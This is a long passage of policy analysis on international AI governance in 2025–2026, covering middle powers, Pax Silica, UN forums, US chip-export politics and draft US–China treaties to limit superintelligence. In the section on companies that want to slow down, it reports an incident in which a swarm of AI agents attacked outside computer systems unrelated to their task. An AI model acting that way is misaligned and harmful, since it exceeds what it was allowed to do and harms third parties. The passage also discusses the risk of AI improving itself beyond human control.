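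Companies often keep their most capable models unreleased. In *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*, Bello (2026) urged Canada and the EU to use their Montreal summit to demand joint visibility into models that their citizens cannot use. This request is more modest than one for a seat in the US–China talks and probably more achievable, because Canada and the EU could make it to the companies as well as to Washington.

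Europeans disagree about how far their rules reach beyond Europe, and Schwab and colleagues set out the two positions. When the EU tightened its data-protection law, companies rebuilt their systems and had no reason to keep a weaker version for other markets. Christoph argues that AI is different, because a developer can sell the same trained model everywhere and give only its European customers the full paperwork. Iradukunda replies that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that a separate model for each market would be too expensive. Christoph allows that frontier models may be an exception, which narrows the disagreement.

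A bigger weakness is that the Commission's most severe sanction would hurt Europeans. If it barred a leading model from the market, European firms would suffer the same loss as in June, this time by their own government's choice. Fines don't have this drawback, so they are the more credible threat.

Outside the EU, the law is much weaker. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, counting the EU as one, for rules on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and the reporting of serious incidents. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law. Apart from the EU, none legally required developers to have their models evaluated. Several governments have set up bodies that test models, but almost none can act on what they find. Governments outside the EU that signed the September call for mandatory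 testing were therefore probably asking for something their own laws did not require.

### Joining a camp

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 as a pact to secure the supply chains for AI models, semiconductors and critical minerals. By August 2026 about two dozen countries had joined, including Japan, Australia and South Korea. Members get access to investment opportunities that outsiders do not. Korba reports in *Europa idzie na wojnę z Chinami. USA sojusznikiem* that the EU joined in June and that the Netherlands, Germany and Greece joined separately. French critics in Atlantico's *Pax Silica* (2026) said that Europe was accepting a structural dependence on American standards and mortgaging its digital sovereignty. The EU joined in the same month that Washington withdrew Anthropic's models. It must have been negotiating before then, so the withdrawal hardly prompted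 its entry, but did not deter it either.

China offered an alternative, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025 and Xi Jinping launched a year later. Washington soon treated membership as a test of loyalty. *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a draft State Department letter to 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI in June. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the drafters wrote, and they called signing the Pax Silica declaration a commitment rather than a subscription.

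In August, Kazakhstan was the only country in both groups. Both powers want its critical minerals, so each had a reason to tolerate its membership in the other's group. Few governments have that option, and the letter was meant to remove it.

By November the United States wanted to turn Pax Silica into a wider economic security pact for partners to endorse in San Francisco on 15 November. EU countries objected that its definitions were vague and that it could restrict their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). The second objection is more serious, because a government that has promised to align its economic security policy with Washington may find it harder to fine an American AI company.

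Washington's partners also objected to the term "superintelligence". Bello notes that Washington has been pressing them to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", although Trump's executive order of 29 September defines the two as the same thing. In October the chair of the International Monetary Fund's steering committee avoided both terms and wrote of "advanced intelligence technologies". Bello worries that if every AI system already counts as superintelligence, lawmakers cannot use the word to mark where stricter checks should begin. China had also resisted the word, keeping to "artificial intelligence" in its text on the SI Dialogue.

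### The UN and the summits

Most countries are not close partners of either the United States or China, and they take part in discussions of AI governance mainly through forums open to all states. Natorski (2025) recounts in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that a UN advisory body complained in 2024 of hundreds of guides and principles for AI but no comprehensive framework that represented everyone. The General Assembly responded in August 2025 by creating a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI governance.

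In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel is co-chaired by Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and may brief the Assembly up to twice a year, according to a United Nations transcript. Its mandate allows it to summarise evidence but not prescribe policy. In June the EU was still looking forward to the panel's first report (EEAS's *EU Statement* (2026)).

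The Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The EU's delegate called it the first dedicated meeting of all UN members on AI governance (EEAS, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, warned in Geneva that this might be "the last generation able to set the terms" for living with machines (EEAS, *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, 2026). Every state could speak at the meeting, but it did not give them the power to set those terms.

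India hosted the latest in a separate series of AI summits in New Delhi in February 2026. Britain had started the series in 2023 with a focus on safety, while India emphasised development and wider access. More than 80 governments endorsed the closing declaration, including China. The United States also endorsed it, after refusing to sign the previous one in Paris. They could all sign because the declaration was not binding. During the summit, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected global governance of AI outright. Natorski had found the same pattern in earlier forums, where states kept control of the agenda and produced only soft law, or non-binding commitments.

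### What other states want

Other governments' complaints about AI have concerned rivalry between the United States and China rather than joint rule by them. Carney spoke in January of great-power rivalry, and the Pax Silica dispute was about having to choose between rivals. If governments had mainly feared joint rule, they should have protested most loudly in late September, when the two powers agreed on the SI Dialogue. In 2009 the mere idea of a G2 had alarmed Europe, Japan and India, but the European protests over the Shenzhen summit were about Ukraine.

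There is more evidence of resistance to the United States alone. Washington withdrew the models, wrote the loyalty letter and pressed its partners to change their vocabulary, and the two companies that the Commission plans to investigate are American. Some of this reflects who sells the technology, since a country can be cut off only by a supplier it relies on. Europeans are also trying to depend less on China, though they lack the chips, infrastructure and models to compete with either power, according to Euronews' *US vs China* (2026).

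The desire for access to AI explains more of these responses than any other motive. It accounts for the countries that joined Pax Silica, the G7's trusted partners, Kazakhstan's double membership and the theme of the India summit. Schwab and colleagues observe that many governments care more about getting a fair share of AI's benefits than about its risks. A guaranteed supply of good models would probably satisfy most of them. It would not satisfy Støre and Stubb, who want someone to control the models, or the governments that want to build their own. These groups are smaller but include some of the richest countries outside the US and China.

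### Sceptics and swing states

Anton Leicht, a critic of middle-power AI policy whose argument Schwab and colleagues test, doubts that such countries can restrain frontier developers at all. He notes that the EU has repeatedly delayed parts of its AI Act, that enforcing it against American companies is politically fragile, and that no international agreement can bind a US government that treats AI as a matter of sovereignty. Countries without a frontier developer suffer AI's disruption and capture few of its gains. Leicht thinks they should concentrate on how AI is used within their borders. A Chatham House study that Schwab and colleagues also review predicts serious coordination only after an AI crisis that crosses borders, because until then private firms will hold the data on what models can do and no institution will have the power to enforce rules.

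The mapping partly supports Leicht's argument. Most of the binding duties it found fall on firms that buy or deploy AI, and the bodies enforcing them were usually already regulating those firms for other reasons. Schwab and colleagues accept that middle powers cannot write treaties that constrain the laboratories, but think these states can build the testing and reporting systems that any treaty would need.

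Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, makes the bolder claim that "technological swing states", countries with real technical ability that belong wholly to neither side, could gain influence by certifying AI for both. Even a developer cannot fully explain why a large model behaves as it does, so regulators rely on certificates, audits and disclosure instead of trying to see inside the model. Tran argues that the United States and China cannot credibly verify each other's AI capabilities or promises, so both would need a third state with trusted institutions to do the certifying.

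In Tran's three cases, the states had some influence, but none checked one power's AI on behalf of the other. South Korea makes over 60% of the world's memory chips and sent more than half of its semiconductor exports to China in 2024. It used that position to win waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix ship American equipment to their Chinese factories, but by mid-2025 the Trump administration was signalling that it might revoke them. Singapore has built respected schemes for auditing AI, which companies and neighbouring states use. India has persuaded other governments to talk more about development. Tran describes the study as an initial exploration and does not claim to prove that a state's position causes its influence.

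Britain's AI Security Institute has tested American models, and in July it assessed a Chinese one, Kimi K3, so a third state can do the technical work of evaluating both countries' models. But the institute tested Kimi K3 with its US government counterpart, and Beijing would be unlikely to accept that partnership as neutral.

The historical record of verification by third states is also discouraging. Washington and Moscow verified their arms treaties themselves, with satellites and later with their own inspectors. In Korea, the 1953 armistice assigned Sweden, Switzerland, Poland and Czechoslovakia to check that neither side brought in new weapons. The American-led command ended the inspections in the south three years later, after accusing the north of cheating. Neutral inspectors can report violations, but they are useful only while both sides want to keep the agreement.

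### The levers of 1968, 2009 and 2026

| | 1968 | 2009 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the powers wanted from other states | A promise not to build nuclear weapons | Formal approval of the Copenhagen Accord | Membership of one camp or the other |
| Main lever | Delaying or refusing a signature | The consensus rule | Market access, key supplies and the choice of camp |
| What it won | Inspection terms, reviews and a promise of disarmament talks | A year's delay | Little that binds either power |

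In 1968, West Germany, Sweden and India could all have built a nuclear bomb, so the superpowers improved the Non-Proliferation Treaty to win their promises not to. Today's middle powers lack that leverage because they have no frontier AI model to give up. In 2009, six governments kept the Copenhagen Accord out of UN law because the rules required everyone's consent. But when 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory AI testing in 2026, no rule obliged Washington or Beijing to respond. The SI Dialogue requires nothing of other states, so they have no cooperation to withhold.

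The EU's market gives it leverage that earlier outsiders lacked, because the Commission can fine American companies without US consent. Mexico, for example, had no treaty that gave it power over the firms that built American warheads. Suppliers such as the Netherlands and Taiwan have more leverage than the EU, but most of them depend too much on the United States to use it alone.

Unlike all of these, a state's choice of camp has value only while the two powers compete. Kazakhstan can trade its alignment for concessions, and South Korea could win waivers, because Washington feared pushing them towards Beijing. If the United States and China settled their differences over AI, neither would need to compete for other states' support. Middle powers complain about the rivalry, but it also gives them much of their influence.

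## Domestic opposition to an AI agreement in the United States and China

The AI talks that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 required little of either country, so nobody in either one had much reason to oppose them. A limit on AI would need acceptance in both countries, which SALT II did not get in Washington. An American president could avoid a Senate vote by not calling the agreement a treaty. But Congress could still pass laws on chips, and Beijing has wanted more chips since the first AI talks in 2024. In China nobody can openly overrule Xi, though ministries and companies may influence what he is willing to sign.

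### The chip rule and the cabinet

On 16 November, as Trump left for Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries. Under the rule, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a licence to send such chips to any data centre that supplies large amounts of computing power to companies based in China. They also need one to send them to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, where Washington sees a high risk of diversion to China, unless the buyer is American-owned. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions.

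In a Bureau of Industry and Security press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Commerce Department said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Departments rarely say this about their own rules. Commerce had been quarreling publicly with the Treasury over Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that had reportedly bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips. Megaspeed has been accused of illegally shipping chips to China, and in December 2025 the company said there was no evidence of this.

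Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that his department and three others had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on an export control list, but that "Commerce has the pen" (Catalini and Rugaber, *Nvidia Scandal Sparks Trump Cabinet Split*). *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) quotes sources who say Trump approved chip curbs three times while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick held them up. The administration disputes that account. Bessent also leads the AI talks with China, so the official most likely to negotiate a limit is among those who pushed hardest for tighter chip controls.

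The quarrel became a scandal when Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned after admitting to an affair with a Megaspeed executive, according to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). American intelligence reportedly suspects that she is a Chinese spy, which China denies. According to Trump, Huang said he had no idea. Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November, less than two weeks after he left. NPR reported that the board, citing input from the US government, saw no national security risk in his return. On 3 December Huang told a Senate hearing that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News. A Justice Department official said there was no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company.

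The scandal damaged Nvidia, which had long been the leading corporate advocate of selling chips to China and was the American company with the most to gain from giving Beijing what it wants.

Trump has not settled the matter. On the day of the announcement, he told reporters that acting could cause "a blow-up with China", that he understood both sides and that he would make a decision (Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman, 2026, *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House*). In December 2025, he had agreed to license sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, called that decision "nuts". A Brookings article defended it, arguing that controls must balance America's technological lead against its companies' share of the world market.

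The Chinese foreign ministry called the November rule "economic coercion" that ran counter to the two countries' common understandings, according to PTI's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026). Beijing promised to take any countermeasures it considered necessary. Xi met Trump anyway, so chip controls at their present level do not prevent talks. They may still prevent an agreement that requires China to give something up.

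### Congress and the voters

Many members of Congress want the president to have less freedom over chip exports. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), welcomed the Commerce rule and said the best American chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Several bills have aimed to make such limits permanent.

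| Bill | What it would do | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Make chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones | Passed the Senate in a defence bill in October 2025, but negotiators dropped it that December |
| Remote Access Security Act | Extend export controls to chips that foreigners use over the internet | Passed the House by 369 to 22 in January 2026 |
| AI Overwatch Act | Let Congress block chip sales to China, as it can block arms sales | Passed a House committee by 42 to 2 in January 2026 |

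The AI Overwatch Act matters most for an agreement because a president who wanted to offer Beijing chips in return for restraint would have to get the sale past Congress. Congress might also be able to override a veto, since 369 to 22 is far more than the two-thirds majority needed.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections and will control them from January 2027. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, 2026) concludes that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also finds that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well, and that strong AI legislation is now much more likely, though Trump would still have to sign it. The law firm WilmerHale expects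 hearings and subpoenas on AI. Democrats are unlikely to make it easier to offer China chips, since Biden started the current export controls and Sullivan was among the loudest critics of loosening them.

Public alarm about AI had grown before the elections. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading laboratories in a post of gambling with people's lives. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduced the post about a week later, when it had 172 million views. That month Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. The bill would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

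Americans already favoured caution in polls taken before the alarm. Gallup found in 2025 that 80% of American adults wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI's development. The Pew Research Center found that half were more concerned than excited about AI, and only a tenth were more excited than concerned. Voters also seem less hostile to China than Congress is. In another Pew survey that year, 77% had an unfavourable view of the country, but the share calling it an enemy had fallen to 33%, from 42% in 2024. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs found that 53% preferred cooperation and engagement with China, up from 40% in 2024.

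None of these polls asked about a treaty with Beijing, but public opinion could still help bring one about. The usual American argument against slowing down is that China would not. Trump used it in September, saying that the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI wins". A Chinese promise to slow down too would weaken that argument, much as Xi's climate target helped Obama in 2014. So a campaign for domestic rules could end up needing an agreement with China to answer its opponents.

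### Companies that want to slow down

Four days after Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026): AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems unrelated to their task. He thought that delaying critical levels of capability by even a year or two could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

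Amodei's plan has three steps. AI companies would first give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made coordination difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, including China. Amodei also asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to stop Chinese firms from renting such chips abroad. The November rule partly did this.

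Slowing AI development and tightening export controls are compatible if the leader can use its lead to work on safety. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, so if only American companies paused development for a year, a Chinese company would probably pass them. Tighter controls could widen the gap and allow a longer slowdown without China's consent. They also make that consent harder to get, and Amodei wrote that global pacing would require it.

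Anthropic wanted the controls well before it wanted the slowdown. Testifying for the company to a Senate committee in December, Chhabra (2025) called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. The company also has a commercial interest, because cheaper Chinese models compete with its own. But someone who feared both Chinese dominance and fast AI would probably propose much the same thing, so this does not show that Amodei is insincere.

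*'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that within a day, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call to slow down. Huang had already opposed slowing down. Other critics attacked the plan from opposite directions. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) sided with Trump, while *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) accused Amodei of agitating for an AI Cold War.

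In November Amodei proposed legislation with speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also wrote that stopping or pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable", and that authoritarian states must not build it first. He welcomed the incident channel with China but wanted Washington to hold "the line on export controls".

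OpenAI's leaders, Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of limit on 30 November. They wanted laboratories to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise that limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web reported that they suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

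A cap on AI capability would let Chinese companies catch up, so it should suit Beijing better than Amodei's plan, which would keep them behind. But if companies can game the capability measurements, neither government could rely on the other's figures.

### Beijing's answer

The Chinese government responded to Amodei's September essay almost as if the US government had written it. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry saw the essay as more evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony in AI". The foreign ministry was milder, warning that "fearmongering" and vicious competition would disrupt global AI governance. The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) quotes an editorial in the state-backed Global Times that called the essay a "Cold War playbook". The editorial shared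 Amodei's fear that people could lose control of AI, but argued that shutting China out would make this more likely.

Chinese researchers quoted by Global Times objected that Amodei wanted cooperation and containment at the same time. One of them, Xiang Ligang, said Amodei concedes that slowing AI will need China's help, yet wants to use chips, computing power and models to hold China back. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

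Western analysts mostly expect China to refuse a ceiling while it is behind. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that Beijing will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. American policy has given Beijing another reason to refuse. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how early American concern about misuse of AI by anyone turned into an effort to slow China in particular, beginning with the export controls of October 2022. After that experience, Beijing will probably distrust further safety arguments.

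The two governments may also fear different things. In Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), *AI Safety*, a set of forecasts from before the September summit, Kevin Allison writes that Beijing's main concern is protecting the Communist Party. Emily Otto sees common ground in keeping control of AI, since neither country could tolerate a system that improved itself beyond anyone's control. Xi's public support for human control of AI fits Otto's view, as does a recent article in which the head of China's Ministry of State Security called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks.

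Debate inside China is hard to measure because censorship hides much of it. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang 2026) gives a rare view of opinion among Chinese AI developers. On 13 September, DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote that AI would soon match his own skills and that he had no choice but to join "the cruel arms race", because other companies would keep building regardless. He said that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as grave as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. He cut short his remarks on communism, explaining that he feared the censors. The post spread widely, and prominent outlets, including a state-owned one, covered it sympathetically.

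Liu's reasoning about the race closely resembles the American argument that it is pointless for one country to slow down alone. But Zhang finds that the Chinese technologists who know American researchers best are beginning to think that anti-China ideology is the researchers' only motive. Zhang adds that Chinese political analysts often look for a coordinated plot and miss how sincerely some Americans hold their beliefs and how bitterly they disagree with one another. Amodei's essay may therefore have alienated the Chinese readers most likely to support restraint.

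Some senior Chinese scientists support an AI agreement. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu, signed an international statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Such scientists can advise officials, but China has no elections or independent legislature through which the public could force the government to listen to them.

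### Who wants equality

SALT II set the equal ceilings that Senator Jackson had demanded, but he called it appeasement because he thought it favoured Moscow. In 2026 Beijing is demanding equality, while the Americans most worried about China want the United States to keep its lead in AI.

| | Slow down frontier AI? | Let China buy advanced chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Yes | No |
| Huang | No | Yes |
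| Trump | No | Sometimes |
| Chinese government | Not while behind | Yes |

An agreement that China would sign probably needs support from Americans who accept both restraint on AI and equal terms with China, and few prominent Americans accept both. Trump and Huang object to restraint itself, so better terms from China might not change their minds. Amodei supports restraint but wants it to be unequal. Moolenaar objects to China and would probably oppose selling it chips whatever it promised about AI.

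In a hypothetical negotiation over an AI slowdown, the only open question is how long a lead the United States may keep. American supporters of the deal insist on at least six months, while Beijing will accept no more than three. Washington could offer chips in exchange for a longer lead, but the chips would help Chinese companies catch up, which would shorten the lead that the American supporters want to protect.

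Carter could use the MX missile to win votes for SALT II because the treaty allowed each side one new type of land-based missile. Tighter chip controls would be the natural concession to hawks in 2026, but they would give Beijing another reason not to sign. New spending on AI safety or cyber defence might win votes without that drawback, though it would do little to persuade members of Congress who mainly want to stay ahead of China.

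## Proposed US–China AI agreements and their terms for other states

Neither the US nor China has published a draft agreement to limit AI, but researchers outside government have written several. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out fifteen articles with a commentary. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit whose researchers expect a superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone. The paper uses "superintelligence" for an AI much smarter than people at every mental task, whereas the Trump administration uses the word for AI in general.

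### Equal limits and unequal starting points

The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for a model it released in December 2024. Developers need inspectors' approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations but not for smaller ones. Owners must keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips in a declared and monitored building. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need about a week to reach 10²² operations but two years to reach 10²⁴, so one small hidden cluster could do little.

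Better methods would eventually make these limits ineffective, so the draft also restricts research. The number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. Researchers in a state outside the agreement could keep finding such methods even with few chips.

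Washington and Beijing would each gain assurance that the other was not building superintelligence in secret. The United States would give up more because it would lose its lead, as Scher and colleagues admit. Both would accept the same limits as everyone else, which the United States and the Soviet Union did not do in the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

Under the draft, developers would keep the models they had already trained but could retrain them only slightly. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed the new limit, most of them American or Chinese. Newcomers would not be allowed to train models to match them. A cut-off date could again exclude India, as the one in the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did. Open-weight models would reduce this disadvantage, since nobody can recall them, as the draft acknowledges.

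Delay would make the terms harsher. The draft lets people use existing models freely, but according to its commentary, this would be unsafe once an AI could do much of the work of AI research. Governments would then have to control how people use models as well as how companies train them. If AI has reached that point, as Amodei's September essay suggests, an agreement would have to monitor the use of AI in every member state. That would demand much more of other countries than a limit on training, which few of them do.

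### A council of two

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members, and it could act only if all its members agreed. It would appoint the head of a technical body that counts chips and monitors training, and either power could veto that body's decisions. The commentary compares the Council to the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, but that board has 35 members. Under the 2025 text, the Council is expected to admit other states with significant power or "specific leverage over AI development". MIRI's *Summary* (2026) is less definite, describing the Council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" the two countries.

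The two powers would also do much of the inspecting. A training run between the two thresholds would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, wherever in the coalition it took place. A well-funded university laboratory in Lyon could reach the lower threshold in a week, and its run would then need both approvals. The technical body would pass everything it learned to Washington and Beijing, while other members would depend on what the Council chose to share.

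Any member could request an inspection of a suspicious site at 24 hours' notice, but the Council would have to approve it unanimously. China and the United States could therefore each block inspections on their own territory, while Brazil could block none. The draft borrows these inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council votes to stop it. Even the UN Charter requires a permanent member of the Security Council to abstain from votes on the peaceful settlement of its own disputes. Washington and Beijing could fall back on their satellites and spies, but most other members could not.

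The veto also weakens the draft's answer to its American critics. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that Beijing wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat, while American law would hold American companies to the rules. Senators who share this view will not accept a treaty that lets China refuse inspections.

Washington and Beijing could together amend any article, and the change would take effect for every member. Other members could send recommendations and attend a review conference every three years. According to the commentary, revisions would need substantial support from the members, but the article on amendments gives the other members no vote. Under the non-proliferation treaty, an amendment binds only the states that ratify it.

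Leaving would also be hard, because a departing state would have to give twelve months' notice and remove or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. For South Korea, that could mean giving up the Samsung and SK Hynix factories. The same rule would apply to the United States and China, though it is unclear who would enforce it against them.

The Netherlands would lose control of its chokepoint in the chip supply chain, because sales of chipmaking equipment would need the Council's consent even between members. Beijing could veto an ASML shipment to Taiwan, and Washington could veto one to China.

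Taiwan could hardly become a member while China claims it. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the three-way agreement with the United States under which the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects Taiwan's nuclear plants. They overlook that China would get a detailed record of TSMC's production, because the technical body would share all its information with China.

### Joining and refusing

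Members could buy AI chips from one another with a presumption of approval and use them for permitted purposes, such as running existing models. Council members would pay for the regular budget. In a later essay on states that stay out, MIRI also proposes technical help for poorer countries and access to the coalition's computing clusters. These benefits are more definite than the "fullest possible" exchange that the non-proliferation treaty promised. But the Council could cap the world's yearly output of AI chips, so it could not guarantee anyone a supply.

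Other states have recent reason to doubt such promises. Several governments aligned their AI policies with Washington, hoping for better access to chips than China would get. In May 2026 Washington cleared sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to about ten Chinese companies. ORF Middle East, a Dubai think tank, observes that the governments that aligned with Washington may reasonably ask what they gained from their concessions.

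Some states might join a halt without much persuasion. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a 2026 game theory paper, challenges the assumption that pausing goes against a state's interest. A country with no frontier developer gives up less in a halt than the leading countries do, and it faces the same danger from a superintelligence built elsewhere.

A state that refused to join would get no AI chips and no machines for making them. Members would need the technical body's permission to sell it any other chips made with 28-nanometre or finer technology, including the processors in most phones. The state's companies might also lose the right to sell AI services in member states. If a member had credible evidence that the state was trying to build superintelligence, the member could sabotage the project, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. It would normally have to try sanctions first, but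 would not need a vote. The Council would review the attack afterwards, and an attacker with a seat on the Council could veto any finding against itself. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

The draft forbids annexation and regime change and requires any attack to stop when the threat ends. Still, it would authorize by treaty the kind of attack on China's nuclear program that Kennedy's advisers discussed only in private. An older parallel is the Troppau protocol of 1820, which Britain refused to endorse.

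Scher and colleagues defend this severity by arguing that the world has survived four states getting the bomb despite the non-proliferation treaty, but might not survive a single superintelligence. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to a wartime alliance, in which rivals such as Churchill and Stalin worked together against a worse enemy. The essay concedes that the danger from AI is not yet as clear as an invading army. A government that doubts the danger would see the treaty as two great powers claiming a right to bomb its data centres.

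### Other places to start

Belfield's Cambridge paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) proposes an AI regime that would begin with American allies. An international agency would grow out of the existing government institutes that test AI, and it would check safety and spread the benefits. Only countries that met its standards could import the most advanced chips. Belfield thinks chips suit this kind of control better than nuclear goods, because each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

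This plan would let allies help write the rules and leave China to accept them later. The United States and its allies would meanwhile build frontier AI together, and agreements with adversaries would come in the project's last phase. Beijing would probably object to this plan, as it did to Amodei's.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, recommends strict oversight of AI projects that use more than a set amount of computing power. A network of national testing institutes would audit developers and could halt projects that posed unacceptable risks. Other states with such institutes would therefore take part in inspections, which the MIRI draft largely reserves for the United States and China.

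The journalist Sebastian Mallaby proposed a deal closer to the bargain of 1968. According to Financial Radars' *Op-Ed*, a summary of his article, Washington would scrap its chip controls in return for a joint US–China strategy to keep advanced AI from rogue actors. The two powers would keep building advanced AI while policing everyone else. That suits both governments better than a ban, but it offers other states no promise of restraint. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* makes a narrower case for joint action against criminals and terrorists, whom few governments would defend.

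*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on deterrence and needs no treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former CEO of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state seeking sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and eventually by bombing it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. They also propose keeping chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and rogue states.

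States that could not carry out such sabotage would have no influence over when it happened. Some might still be harmed, since the Gulf data centres that will hold American chips could become targets in a dispute between Washington and Beijing.

A draft agreement written for middle powers would start without either superpower. It borrows the training limits and inspections of the MIRI text and would take effect once its members accounted for 20% of the world's output and 20% of its population. The EU, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia easily meet the output threshold but have less than a tenth of the world's population, so they would need India or many developing countries to join. Members would then impose export controls, and eventually embargoes, on any state that kept racing. The plan is vulnerable because Washington could threaten members one at a time, and several of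 them depend on American protection.

*Great Power Rivalry, Shared Responsibilities*, by Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, makes the most modest proposal, that China and the United States take their 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons to the other nuclear states. The two would set the agenda together without endorsing a formal "G2". Seven other states have nuclear weapons, and two of them, Britain and France, have already accepted the principle of human control. India might still object to a text that Washington and Beijing had prepared, as it did in 2009. But a refusal would do little damage, because a state that let a computer make its launch decisions would mostly endanger itself and its neighbours, and would gain no lead over the two powers.

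*Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, also finds more room for agreement where AI meets nuclear weapons than elsewhere in either field. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports the experts' warning that an AI interfering with a nuclear command network could leave one government only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked.

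| Proposal | Who starts | What joining brings | Who checks | What the two powers give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China | Chips, under supervision | A technical body and the two powers | Large training runs |
| Belfield | The United States and its allies | Imports of advanced chips | An international agency | Unregulated development |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | No signatories | Nothing to join | Each state's own spies | A safe bid for dominance |
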